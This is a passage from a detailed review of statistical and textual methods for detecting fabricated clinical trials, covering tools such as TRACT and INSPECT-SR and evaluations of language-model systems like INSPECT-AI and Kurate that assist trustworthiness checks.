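Carlisle had surveyed only six anaesthetic journals and two general ones. In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) examined all 568 eligible trials, on any subject, that PubMed added between 1 and 18 February 2022. They found extreme results in 26.2%, against the 10% expected.

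| Result in 568 trials | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Groups too alike (most extreme 5%) | 28 | 45 |
| Groups too different (most extreme 5%) | 28 | 104 |
| Groups far too different (most extreme 0.1%) | 0.6 | 53 |

Most of the excess is in trials whose groups were too different, whereas copying one group to make the other would make them too similar. Confusion between standard errors and standard deviations could explain 32 of the 149 extreme results. Without those, 20.6% of the trials were still extreme.

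Correlation between variables could account for much of the rest. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the variables in a trial, only 3.3% of trials had groups that were too alike, which is fewer than expected by chance. Trials with groups that were too different were still more common than expected even at a correlation of 0.8, which they consider unlikely across a whole table. Extreme results appeared in 34.6% of trials with more than seven baseline variables, against 18.9% of the others. Correlation would have this effect because the distortion it causes grows with each added variable, but so would genuine faults, which are easier to detect with more data.

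Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials with and without stratified allocation, or between coarse and fine rounding. Small trials were about twice as likely as large ones to have groups that were too alike (10.8% against 5.2%). This fits the suspicion that small trials are easier to fake but doesn't prove it. Klang and Olsson did not examine individual trials, so their survey can't show how many were fabricated, badly randomised or misprinted. They recommend the method for choosing trials to examine more closely, which seems about right.

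### The dispute over spine trials

Two careful readings of the same table can lead to very different conclusions, as a disagreement about spine research shows. Levayer and colleagues began their survey after other researchers questioned a group of back-pain trials that reported far better results than any others in the field. To find out whether the problem was widespread, they applied Stouffer's method to 167 trials from four spine journals. They used only counts, such as the number of smokers, because some of these journals round averages heavily.

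Five trials had a combined p-value above 0.99, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. Levayer and colleagues offered explanations for three of them. One came from the research group already under suspicion. Another had randomised in blocks within each country, which works like stratification. The third had only 15 people in each group, too few for the test Levayer and colleagues had used. They concluded that the data showed no evidence of systemic fraud, and that readers could "generally assume" that trials in these journals were genuine.

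Bolland and colleagues reanalysed the same figures and thought this far too reassuring. More than half the trials (98 of 167) had five p-values or fewer, which is probably too few to judge a trial unless the p-values are very skewed. Of the ten trials with at least ten p-values, two were above the 0.99 threshold. Three of the flagged trials had at least five p-values, and a journal has since retracted one of them.

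Counts also cause problems for this method. In a small trial only a few different p-values are possible, and both groups will often have the same number of smokers, which gives a p-value of 1. Stouffer's method can't handle a p-value of 1, because the z-score would be infinite. Levayer and colleagues substituted a z-score of 3. With that rule, a trial with five variables reaches a combined figure of 0.996 if only two of them match exactly and the other three have ordinary p-values of 0.5.

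The trial with 15 people per group illustrates the problem. Levayer and colleagues used a test better suited to small numbers, got a combined p-value of 0.91, and no longer considered the trial a concern. But Bolland and colleagues found that ten of the 11 separate p-values lay between 0.49 and 0.85, when they should have been scattered across the whole range. Across the two-group trials, Bolland and colleagues also found 20–25% more variables than expected in which the groups' counts differed by only one or two people.

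Their main objection is that nobody should infer fraud, or its absence, from such patterns. An odd pattern may come from an error or a poor choice of test. An ordinary pattern doesn't show that a trial is genuine, because the method was built to find outliers and misses many kinds of false data. Levayer and colleagues acknowledged most of this in their paper. Their narrower finding, that these trials showed little sign of non-random allocation, is defensible, but it doesn't justify their advice to assume that the trials are genuine.

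### What participant records reveal

Carlisle's experience as an editor supports the critics. Of the 73 submissions in which he found false data, 61 had unremarkable baseline p-values. He detected most of them through the participant records instead.

He looked for copying by colouring the cells of each spreadsheet so that duplicates stood out, and by plotting each column in the order the authors had supplied it. He also deleted the whole-number part of each value and examined the decimals, which stay the same if somebody copies a column and adds 10 to every entry. To judge whether a repeat was suspicious, he had a computer reshuffle the values many times and count how often a repeat as striking appeared by chance.

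The chance of a repeated run of values depends heavily on the type of data. Suppose a column lists the weights of 100 people in whole kilograms, with an SD of 12. Two people chosen at random have about a 1 in 43 chance of having the same weight. The chance that some run of six weights reappears elsewhere in the column, in the same order, is around one in a million. In a column of 100 yes-or-no answers, runs of six will repeat dozens of times. Even an unlikely repeat may be a copy-and-paste accident, so an editor still has to ask how it happened.

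Copying is easy to miss. Carlisle did not notice repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants, with details such as age, height or weight changed, and he discovered this only when he compared the three files.

The last digits of measurements are another clue. In precise measurements they should be nearly random, with each digit from 0 to 9 appearing about 10% of the time, but people who make up numbers may favour some digits over others. Genuine data can also be far from this even spread, because nurses who read blood pressure from a dial tend to round to the nearest 10.

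In some kinds of data, first digits follow the Newcomb-Benford law, under which the share of values that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). So 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Crone and Green cite studies in medicine and other fields that used this law to distinguish retracted papers from genuine ones. Among other requirements, they list at least 250 observations and values that ideally range from 1 to 100,000. Few measurements in a trial meet these requirements; adult heights in centimetres, for example, nearly all begin with 1.

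Inventing each column separately tends to destroy the relationships between columns. Taller people usually weigh more, and babies born earlier usually weigh less. A forger may get the average and spread of height and weight right but leave the two unrelated. Dates are just as hard to keep consistent, because each participant must join the trial before the first treatment and finish after it. Some impossible dates are honest errors, as when spreadsheet software reads 3 April as 4 March.

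Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, turned such checks into a standard procedure. They collected 120 checks that others had proposed, of which 48 needed participant records and another 18 worked better with them. The final version, *The Individual Participant Data Integrity Tool* (2024), has 31 items, 18 of them for participant records. These cover repeated patterns, correlations, dates, the order of allocation and agreement with the published paper, among other things. The process is partly automated. A user rates each item as having no issues, minor issues or major issues, and the ratings lead to a decision to accept the trial, ask for more information or exclude it.

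Hunter and colleagues tried the tool on 73 trials in newborn babies whose investigators had shared their records. It flagged at least one possible issue in 57 of them (78%). Most of the issues were minor, or were honest errors that the investigators could resolve, and the team excluded only three trials. The reasons for exclusion included major discrepancies between the records and the published paper, and variables that should have been closely related but weren't.

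A reviewer also assessed 13 datasets without being told which ones had known problems, and rejected all five bad datasets and accepted the other eight. This is encouraging, but five out of five is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of only about half. Journal editors had supplied the bad datasets, so someone had already detected their problems, and more skilful forgeries may be harder to find. In 2025, Cochrane still listed validation of the tool as future work.

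### When researchers invent data on purpose

Known frauds are a poor test of any detection method, because they exclude the frauds that nobody has detected. Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, avoided this problem by paying psychologists to fabricate data. In the first experiment, 39 researchers invented means and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Hartgerink and colleagues compared these with 36 genuine sets of results from a large international project.

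In the second experiment, 28 researchers invented data for individual participants in a Stroop test, where people name the colour in which a word is printed and are slower if the word names a different colour. Each researcher received €100, with another €100 for the three whose data were hardest to detect. Twenty-one genuine datasets served as a comparison.

| Check | Invented sets flagged | Genuine sets flagged |
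|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: too many high p-values for sex differences | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
| Anchoring: SDs too alike within the same condition | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Anchoring: SDs too alike across all conditions | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| Stroop: first digits of the average response times | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |
| Stroop: last digits (at most) | 2 of 28 | 2 of 21 |

The check for too many high p-values, which is similar to Carlisle's method, did no better than chance overall. But the experiment was a hard test for it, because there were only four p-values to combine and the researchers typed their figures into a spreadsheet that immediately showed the resulting p-values, so they could avoid suspicious ones. Someone who fabricates a baseline table may never calculate the p-values.

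The two rows on SDs show how much the results depend on the test's assumptions. Comparing SDs within the same condition caught nearly a quarter of the invented sets with no false alarms. Comparing them across all conditions flagged every set, genuine or invented, because it assumed that all answers had the same natural spread, although some were distances in miles and others were numbers of births.

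Effect size was one of the best clues to fabrication. In the anchoring experiment, more than half of the invented effects were larger than every genuine one. In the Stroop experiment, 25 of the 28 invented effects fell outside the range of the genuine ones, mostly above it. The spread of the SDs separated the two Stroop sets perfectly, but only because genuine data were available for comparison. With the usual 5% threshold and no comparison data, the same test would have flagged all 49 datasets, genuine and invented.

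When a treatment has been studied many times, a new trial's effect can be compared with those in earlier trials. Unusually large effects drew attention to the suspect back-pain trials. But a new drug has no earlier trials to compare against, and a treatment that really is better will also show an unusually large effect. Published results are also an imperfect basis for comparison because journals prefer large effects.

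Random number generators may help a forger, but the evidence is mixed. In the anchoring experiment, 11 researchers used one, and their fabricated effects were harder to tell from genuine ones. In the Stroop experiment, 19 researchers used one, with no consistent benefit. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against automatic screening with any of these tools, partly because data can look odd in one respect and normal in another.

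### How often authors hand over the records

Participant records reveal much more than summary data, so it matters whether journals can get them. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested these records for the trials it sent to peer review between June 2023 and February 2024, and received them for 59 of the 68 trials analysed (87%). Only 24 of the trials also supplied usable statistical code. One team refused to share records on ethical grounds, and another would share them only if the journal accepted the paper. One team withdrew its submission.

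For six trials (9%), the researchers found errors in their own manuscripts after the journal asked for the data and before anyone else had checked it. Bramley did not test whether the records matched the papers, so the 87% measures willingness to share data rather than honesty.

Requests for raw data have very different results when they target suspicious papers. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, an editor of *Molecular Brain* who wrote *No raw data, no science* (2020), asked for the raw data behind 41 papers whose results looked too good. According to *Can I trust this paper?* (2025), the authors immediately withdrew 21 of them, and the journal rejected 19 more because the data were incomplete or didn't match the results. These were selected papers, mostly laboratory studies, so we can infer little from them about trials in general. Some authors may have withdrawn their papers to avoid the work of providing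 the data.

An editor can make publication depend on the answer, but only before the paper is published. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) notes that systematic reviewers rarely have participant records.

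## What do the text, the registration and the authors' record add, and how is a verdict reached?

Reviewers who cannot get participant records can still examine a report's wording, its registry entry and its authors' other work. In *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*, Alfirevic and Weeks (2024) collected 284 questions from checks that others had proposed, including statistical ones. Many were duplicates, and they condensed the list to 77. By their count, written evidence could give a clear yes or no to only 23. The other 54 depend largely on the reader's judgement, so a verdict depends a good deal on how investigators weigh one sign against another.

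### Copied and ill-fitting text

Anyone who invents a trial has to write several thousand words about it, and copying from a real paper saves effort. Some copying is harmless, such as the paragraph about measuring blood pressure that researchers often reuse when they run similar trials. Copied results are harder to excuse, because two different groups of patients should not produce the same table.

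Someone who copies text carelessly may leave in details that don't fit the trial, such as a pregnancy test in a trial of men or an injection in a trial of tablets. These details show that the text came from somewhere else, although the source may be the authors' own previous paper.

Paraphrasing software swaps words for synonyms so that plagiarism detectors won't recognise a copied passage. It also mangles technical terms and can turn "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". No cancer specialist would write that, but an author with little English might run an honest draft through the same software. Alfirevic and Weeks include very unusual wording in their list, but they warn that fraudulent research can be hard to tell from good research reported badly, and they advise asking the authors. Current language models paraphrase fluently, so odd synonyms will probably become rarer in new papers.

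### The language of fraudulent papers

Some researchers have looked for subtler signs in the prose. In 2016 David Markowitz and a colleague compared nearly 250 fraudulent papers with a similar number of genuine ones and concluded that the fraudulent ones were harder to understand. In *Retractions Revisited* (2026), Markowitz repeated the comparison with 800 papers published between 2013 and 2025 that journals had retracted for fraud.

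To find fraudulent papers, Markowitz used two language models to classify 16,663 retraction notices by whether they described fraud, and a third to settle disagreements. Markowitz then paired each fraudulent paper with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, nearly always on the same topic. A word-counting program measured five features, which Markowitz combined into an index of obfuscation. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

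| Feature | Expected in fraudulent papers | Found | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | More | More | 0.23 |
| Abstract wording | More | More | 0.28 |
| Causal words, such as "because" | More | More | 0.16 |
| Positive words | Fewer | Fewer | 0.28 |
| Readability | Harder to read | Easier to read | 0.35 |
| Combined index | Higher | Higher | 0.27 |

These differences are small. With a d of 0.27, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score higher on the index than a randomly chosen genuine one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The largest of the five differences was also in the opposite direction from the one expected. Markowitz suggests that paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts, may write in a simple, formulaic style, but calls this speculative.

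Fraudulent papers also had fewer adjectives, by about half a standard deviation. Markowitz thinks people who describe something that didn't happen have fewer details to draw on. If so, the writing may be vague because the events were invented, rather than because the writers were trying to hide the invention. But counting adjectives is a crude way to measure detail.

None of these models is accurate enough to judge a single paper. A statistical model using the five features classified 60.7% of papers correctly. One using more than 100 word categories reached 71.6%, correctly identifying 75.1% of the fraudulent papers and 68.0% of the genuine ones. The best model, which used individual words and word pairs, reached 75.6%. Half the papers in these tests were fraudulent, a much higher share than a reader would encounter. If 50 papers in every 1,000 were fraudulent, the model with 71.6% accuracy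 would flag about 38 of them along with 304 genuine papers, so eight in nine flagged papers would be genuine. Markowitz agrees that the accuracy is too low for forensic use.

Even these figures may not apply to trials, because the papers were mostly biomedical but not confined to trials, and the definition of fraud included manipulated images. Markowitz also did not match the pairs on the authors' country or first language, so the models may have learned partly to recognise groups of writers rather than fraud.

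### Registration, recruitment and ethics approval

A forger has to make a paper agree with documents held elsewhere, some of which are dated, and the most useful of these is the registry entry. For trials that began after 2010, TRACT, the checklist by Mol and colleagues, requires registration before the trial starts, or at most two weeks after recruitment begins. Investigators who register late can write down their "planned" outcome after seeing the results. Late registration is also what one would expect if somebody made up the trial afterwards.

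Late registration is too common to be strong evidence of fabrication. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) examined 95 trials from Cochrane reviews, and 56% failed or possibly failed the check for registration in advance. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, reviewers applied TRACT to the 14 full-text trials whose participant records they didn't have. All 14 failed, chiefly over registration, sample size or a change of main outcome. Many of them were probably real trials run by people who were careless about the rules.

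When a trial was registered in advance, a reader can compare the plan with the paper to see whether the main outcome or the recruitment dates may have changed. TRACT treats a gap of more than 15% between the planned and actual number of participants as a major concern. The guidance for INSPECT-SR, a newer tool from Wilkinson and colleagues, advises against penalising trials that recruit too few people. The INSPECT-SR approach seems better, since real trials often struggle to find participants and a forger can report whatever number was planned. Investigators can also edit a registry entry years later to match the paper, so a reader needs to see the entry's history as well as its current version. Software such as *RegCheck* (2026) can help with the comparison by using a language model to find the relevant passages, leaving the judgement to the user.

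Implausibly fast recruitment is a more direct sign that a trial may not have taken place. If a hospital delivers 3,000 babies a year and a complication affects 2% of pregnancies, it will see about 60 cases a year. A report that it recruited 200 women with the complication in 12 months needs an explanation, though there may be a good one, such as referrals from other hospitals. A paper can also be submitted too early. If the main outcome is live birth and the authors submitted their paper three months after the last woman became pregnant, they can't have known all the results.

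Mol and colleagues list other details that don't fit how trials work. Some people nearly always drop out of a long trial, so a report with no losses over many months is suspicious. A report is also suspicious if the losses leave exactly 50 or 100 people in each group. Another warning sign is a trial that compares a tablet, an injection and a placebo but describes only one kind of placebo, because the investigators would have needed both dummy tablets and dummy injections to hide who got what.

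Ethics approval is hard to verify because a forger can easily supply the committee name and reference number that a report should include. In *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewers tried to check ethics approval and other matters in 206 COVID-19 trials. They excluded 59 (29%), most often because registration was late or missing, and left another 79 (38%) undecided, mainly because they were uncertain about ethics approval. They sent authors 165 queries and got 35 replies.

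### The authors' other work

People who fabricate one trial often fabricate more, as Yoshitaka Fujii did, so investigators search the Retraction Watch database for the authors' earlier retractions and count how many trials the team has published. TRACT treats it as a possible concern if a first author publishes more than three trials a year, or if a trial has three or fewer authors. Comparing papers can also reveal problems that no single paper would show. *Effective quality control in the medical literature* reports that doubts about the back-pain trials began when reviewers noticed that three outliers in a large review had the same first author.

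An author's record is still indirect evidence. Two researchers may share a name, some retractions follow honest, self-reported errors, and someone who fabricates data but has never been caught has a clean record. Assessors also risk judging researchers by where they work. The list of checks that Wilkinson and colleagues tested included the country of the trial, but the final version of INSPECT-SR leaves it out.

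These checks take a lot of searching even for one paper, because few of the signs can be confirmed or ruled out from the report alone. In *Critical commentary on* a trial of the thyroid drug levothyroxine, the critic looked up the registration date in the Chinese registry, searched two databases for retractions under each author's name, and used the registration number to look for other reports of the same trial.

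| Sign | What the report can show | What needs a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text or tables | Repetition within the report | Copying from other papers |
| Ill-fitting text, odd synonyms | The wording itself | Where the text came from |
| Late or missing registration | No registration number, or a late date | The date in the registry |
| Mismatch with the registry | Only the published version | The original plan and later edits |
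| Implausible recruitment | Dates, centres and numbers | How common the condition is locally |
| Ethics approval | A committee's name and reference number | Whether that committee approved the trial |
| Earlier retractions | Nothing, usually | Retraction databases |

A language model without a search tool is limited to the middle column and whatever it remembers from training.

### Trying out 72 checks

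Reviewers cannot run every check on every trial, so INSPECT-SR's developers first tested which ones were practical. They started with 116 checks, set aside those that needed participant records and a few others, and had reviewers apply the remaining 72 to 95 trials in 50 Cochrane reviews. These reviewers knew how to evaluate trials but did not need experience investigating misconduct, because the tool was meant for ordinary reviewers.

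The reviewers had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials (25%) and serious concerns about another six (6%). Only two of these 30 trials had a retraction or an expression of concern. Forty of the trials took more than three hours each to review.

Reviewers could not carry out many of the checks, especially those that required an author's other papers. They could not test whether the standard deviations across an author's studies were plausible for 99% of the trials, examine the final digits across an author's manuscripts for 90%, or compare dropout patterns across an author's trials for 84%. This is a serious loss because evidence from many trials at once made the case against Fujii so strong. Reviewers also found it hard to detect copied tables unless both papers happened to be in the same review.

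Other checks were easy to apply, but so many trials failed them that a failure revealed little about any one trial. No data were publicly available for most trials (81% failed or possibly failed), and 69% had a problem with the statement of what each author contributed. Markowitz found that papers retracted for fraud were less likely than genuine ones to share their data, but so few trials share data that its absence barely helps to identify the fabricated ones.

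Wilkinson and colleagues worried that some of the reviewers' scepticism was unwarranted. About a fifth of trials failed or possibly failed a check on the statistical tests of their outcomes, and some of these failures probably came from rounding. In a second check, which compared the spread of baseline values between groups, 28% failed or possibly failed. The reviewers used an F test for this, which gives too many false positives when data are skewed. Trials that failed these two checks were not clearly more likely to raise overall concern, but misunderstandings may still have influenced some verdicts. In 23 of the 50 reviews, the reviewer had little or no familiarity with the medical topic, which makes it hard to judge whether a recruitment rate or a treatment effect is believable.

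Eleven checks were associated with overall concern, including implausible baseline or outcome data, contradictions between text and tables, fast recruitment and late registration. But the same reviewers answered the checks and gave the overall verdict, so the associations show what persuaded them, not which signs distinguish false trials from real ones.

### How INSPECT-SR reaches a verdict

The developers next ran a Delphi survey, in which experts score each item, see how the others scored it, and score it again. In the second round, 134 people rated the usefulness of 69 checks from 1 to 9. At least 80% of them had to rate a check 7 or higher for it to be retained, and 29 checks met that threshold. After a series of meetings, the developers kept 21.

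Three of the 21 checks cover retractions and similar notices, for the trial or for the team's other studies. Five cover ethics approval, registration, recruitment and whether the team had the resources to do what it described. Two cover copied or ill-fitting text and manipulated figures. The other 11 cover the results, including impossible means and standard deviations (the GRIM and GRIMMER tests), conflicting participant numbers and implausible treatment effects. At least five checks need information from outside the report: the three on notices and the two comparisons, with the registry and with other publications from the same trial.

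Reviewers use their answers to rate each of the four domains as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns", and then rate the whole trial. The overall rating should usually be at least as bad as the worst domain. There is no scoring threshold. A single finding can justify "serious concerns", as a retraction usually does, and a reviewer who reaches that rating can stop there. Milder concerns in several domains can also justify it when taken together. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial separately, compare their judgements and ask the trial's authors about anything unclear. Reviewers should exclude trials with serious concerns, and run the analysis with and without those with some concerns.

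Simply counting failed checks would treat a missing ethics number as equal to an impossible standard deviation and ignore the links between signs, although it would be easier to apply. Suppose 5% of trials are problematic, and each of three signs is twice as common in problematic trials as in sound ones. If the signs were unrelated, each would double the odds, and a trial with all three would have about a 30% chance of being problematic. But a small hospital with no research office might register late, omit the ethics number and list few authors, all for the same reason. If the three signs always occurred together, they would count as only one, and the chance would be about 10%. Reviewers have to judge how much each sign should count and how closely the signs are linked, because nobody has reliable figures for either.

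*Systematic Reviews and Corrections and Retractions*, Wilkinson's presentation to the US National Academies, applies a draft of the tool to an example trial. The trial reported impossible means and standard deviations for the Apgar score, a whole-number rating of a newborn's condition. The recruitment dates and the control treatment differed between the paper and the registry. The senior author had more than 50 notices in the Retraction Watch database, and another trial from the same team reported almost identical effects on several outcomes. The verdict was "serious concerns". The journal had already retracted the trial, so the first check would have been enough, but in this case the other checks could have led to the same verdict without it.

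Forty people tried the draft tool and gave feedback. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, with the middle half taking 27 to 74 minutes. Of these users, 93% thought their own judgements were reasonable, which is encouraging about the tool's usability but does not measure its accuracy. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that INSPECT-SR is not a diagnostic test for fraud, because honest error usually remains a possible explanation. They acknowledge that forgers could use the list to produce better fakes, but expect it to deter or catch far more forgers than it helps.

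### How TRACT differs

TRACT is meant to identify trials that need a closer look. It has 19 items in seven domains: governance, the author group, the plausibility of the intervention, the timeframe, dropouts, baseline characteristics and outcomes. If most items are of major concern, Mol and colleagues recommend a fuller investigation that includes the participant records. Reviewers use INSPECT-SR, by contrast, to decide whether a trial stays in the review. INSPECT-SR also has more checks on the numbers, including checks for impossible means and standard deviations, which TRACT lacks.

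Mol and colleagues set no formal cut-off either, and reviewers have set their own. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* passed trials that scored 8 or less, a threshold its reviewers called arbitrary. *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage* sorted trials into low, moderate and high risk and treated only the low-risk ones as trustworthy. The fertility review failed any trial with a major concern in even one domain. A trial whose only fault was late registration would fail there but might well pass under the 8-point rule. "Failed TRACT" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the reviewers used.

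People also disagree about the individual items. When several people assessed the same articles with a preliminary version of TRACT, they agreed on 65% of the ratings. They agreed least about whether an effect was much larger than in similar trials, largely because some of them didn't know the field. The pregnancy and childbirth group at Cochrane also had doubts about judging trials by unusual results. Weeks and colleagues suggest that if a trial passes every other check, reviewers should presume an outlying result is legitimate and investigate it when they assess the trial's design as usual.

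### Why retraction is a poor gold standard

Measuring how accurate a check is requires knowing which trials are false. Retraction is public and records a journal's decision, but it is an imperfect standard because that decision depends heavily on the journal. Shivantha and colleagues reported 24 suspect papers to the *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care*, which completed 19 investigations and retracted 18 papers. They reported 11 to the journal *Contraception*, which had resolved none by April 2024. A study that used retraction as its standard would count those 11 papers as sound.

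Late and missing retractions can make a good check look inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trials are problematic and journals have so far retracted ten of them. A perfect checker would flag all 100, but 90 of those flags would count as false alarms if retractions were the standard. A program that only looked up retraction notices would get a perfect score. For this reason, Wilkinson and colleagues caution against using retraction status to calculate the "diagnostic accuracy" of INSPECT-SR.

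Testing a check on retracted trials can also overstate its accuracy, because journals tend to retract trials whose faults somebody has already found, often with the same check. Shivantha and colleagues, for example, used TRACT to help select the papers they reported. The high share of retractions among the completed cases is evidence that their suspicions were often right, but it can't show how many false trials TRACT misses. A language model has a further advantage on retracted trials because its training data may mention the retraction.

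Not every retraction means fabrication, so Markowitz had to rely on what publishers chose to put in their notices. Some of the study's "genuine" papers may also be undetected frauds.

The alternatives also have limits. Researchers can plant errors in real papers or pay people to invent data, so that they know the right answers, but real forgers may behave differently. They can study trials with participant records, as Carlisle did, but careful forgeries may go undetected even then. They can also use expert judgement, but experts can disagree. In the study of 206 COVID-19 trials, two assessors worked independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One assessor in each pair was a beginner, which probably lowered the figure. A senior reviewer had to reassess many of the trials. If a language model disagrees with a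 human verdict in such a study, the model may be wrong, or it may have detected something the human missed.

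## How well do models carry out trial checks when told to?

Much of a trustworthiness check is clerical work, such as finding a registration number, opening the registry, comparing two dates and searching a database for each author's retractions. Language models can do some of this work. Tests by several groups suggest that models read trial reports fairly well but often overlook missing information. The tests provide much less evidence about how well models check the arithmetic, because the two main systems, INSPECT-AI and Kurate, run no numerical consistency checks.

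### INSPECT-AI

*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments of Randomised Clinical Trial Publications* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates part of INSPECT-SR, the 21-check tool from Wilkinson and colleagues. A reviewer uploads the PDF of a trial. An ordinary program extracts the title, authors and references, while a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, looks for the registration number and the dates of the trial. The model adds a short explanation for each value so that the reviewer can find it in the paper and check it.

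INSPECT-AI then searches four outside sources: the Retraction Watch database, two trial registry services and PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Fixed rules, rather than the model, assess the results. For example, the tool flags a possible concern if a trial was registered after recruitment began. The reviewer sees each suggestion with its evidence and can accept, change or override it.

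The tool covers only four of the 21 checks. It looks for a retraction of the trial, for other notices about it, for notices about the team's other studies, and for late or missing registration. It does none of the 11 checks on the results, so a trial that reported impossible means would pass if the four checks found no problems.

Thirteen volunteers tried INSPECT-AI in October and November 2025, and experts from the team that built it added assessments. Together they produced 140 assessments of 95 papers, and 514 answers to individual questions that could be compared with the tool's suggestions. The reviewers agreed with 444 of the suggestions (86.4%). Some of the papers had several reviewers, so the table also shows how often reviewers agreed with each other.

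| Check | Tool and reviewer agreed | Reviewers of the same paper agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction of the trial | 118 of 129 (91.5%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Other notices about the trial | 122 of 127 (96.1%) | 16 of 19 (84.2%) |
| Notices about the team's other studies | 108 of 128 (84.4%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Late or missing registration | 96 of 130 (73.8%) | 8 of 18 (44.4%) |

Agreement with the reviewers does not measure the tool's accuracy here, because they saw its suggestion before giving their own answer. A wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepted counts as an agreement. The retraction row suggests that this happened. Retractions are public record, so reviewers who looked them up should nearly always give the same answer, yet they disagreed on three of 18 papers. Publishers' websites block INSPECT-AI, so it relies on the PDF and the Retraction Watch database, either of which can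 miss a retraction. Reviewers were instructed to check the publisher's site themselves, but Markovic and colleagues suspect that some accepted the tool's suggestion without doing so.

The 86.4% is also a poor measure of Gemini's performance, because three of the four checks depend mostly on databases and on the program that extracts names and titles. In one case, the tool reported a concern about a team's other work because an author had the same name as someone in the Retraction Watch database. A reviewer overruled the tool after noticing that the person in the database was a computer engineer. In another case, the tool flagged a correction that only added a missing acknowledgement. A better language model would not have prevented either error unless the tool also had it compare the two people or read the correction.

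Registration is the check that depends most on what the model reads, and it had the lowest agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from Gemini picking out the wrong date. But reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed on this question less than half the time, so there may often have been no clear right answer. A rule that flags any late registration treats a one-day delay like a two-year delay, and people differ over how much delay matters. The two columns of the table also aren't directly comparable. One paper had eight assessments, ranging from no concerns to serious concerns overall, and eight people are less likely to all agree than a tool and one reviewer are.

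The team offered the volunteers a selection of papers with known problems, so the papers were not a typical sample. Five of the 13 volunteers had never assessed the integrity of a trial before.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Gemini cost $1.34 for the whole pilot and the server cost $77. Markovic and colleagues put the cost of each additional paper at under $0.10. The reviewer's time costs far more. The pilot tested whether people could use the tool and did not measure how much time it saved them.

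### GPT-4o as a reviewer

Au, Qu and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on the TRACT checklist in a case study, *Using artificial intelligence to semi-automate trustworthiness assessment of randomized controlled trials* (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, 2025). Ben Mol, who led the development of TRACT, was a co-author. Markovic and colleagues describe the work as early experimentation. A case study can show how a reviewer might split the checklist with a model, but it can't provide a dependable error rate for trials in general.

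The figures are firmer for GPT-4o on a related task, judging whether flaws in a trial's design could bias its result. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, published in September 2025, gave the model the methods sections of 75 trials. The model's overall rating matched the human consensus for about half of them. This is within the range for human reviewers in earlier studies, where pairs agreed on 16% to 81% of trials.

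Even a model with this accuracy could save work. Normally two people rate each trial and a third settles their disagreements. If the two agree 81% of the time, 100 trials require 219 human assessments. If GPT-4o replaces one of them and agrees with the other 51% of the time, the total falls to 149, because the third person settles 30 more disagreements but one reviewer's 100 assessments are no longer needed. This calculation assumes that the model and the remaining reviewer are right whenever they agree, and it applies to ratings of a trial's design, not its trustworthiness.

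### Kurate and its 4,347 papers

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a much larger and more ambitious system. Vowels and Cummins applied it to 4,347 medical papers, 3,913 of them reports of randomised trials. Kurate uses fixed rules to collect each paper along with its registry entry, protocol and any retraction notice. Language models, which Vowels and Cummins do not name, then extract facts such as the main outcome and the number of participants. The models must give the supporting passage for each fact or mark the fact as unavailable. Kurate scores the paper on eight aspects of design and reporting, grades it from A to F, and separately marks it as evidence to include, flag or exclude.

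Vowels and Cummins tested the extraction on documents in which experts had already marked the relevant passages. Kurate's value matched the experts' label in 221 of 242 cases (91%) for trial protocols and 294 of 370 (79%) for published results. Users would normally give a model the published results, and accuracy on these varied a good deal from item to item.

| Information in the published results | Correct |
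|---|---|
| What the treatment was | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| P-values | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Number of participants | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Effect sizes | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summary statistics | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Confidence intervals | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Percentages and proportions | 10 of 16 (62%) |

The samples are small, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99% for p-values and from 39% to 82% for percentages. Some apparent errors may also come from the test itself, since 88 of the 120 numerical passages contained more than one number and the right answer was not always clear.

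To extract the number of participants, Kurate first collects several candidate values and then chooses one. The correct number was among the candidates in all 46 cases, but Kurate chose the wrong one in eight. A trial report may give the numbers of people planned, randomised, treated and analysed within a page, so a model can read every number correctly and still match the wrong one to a result.

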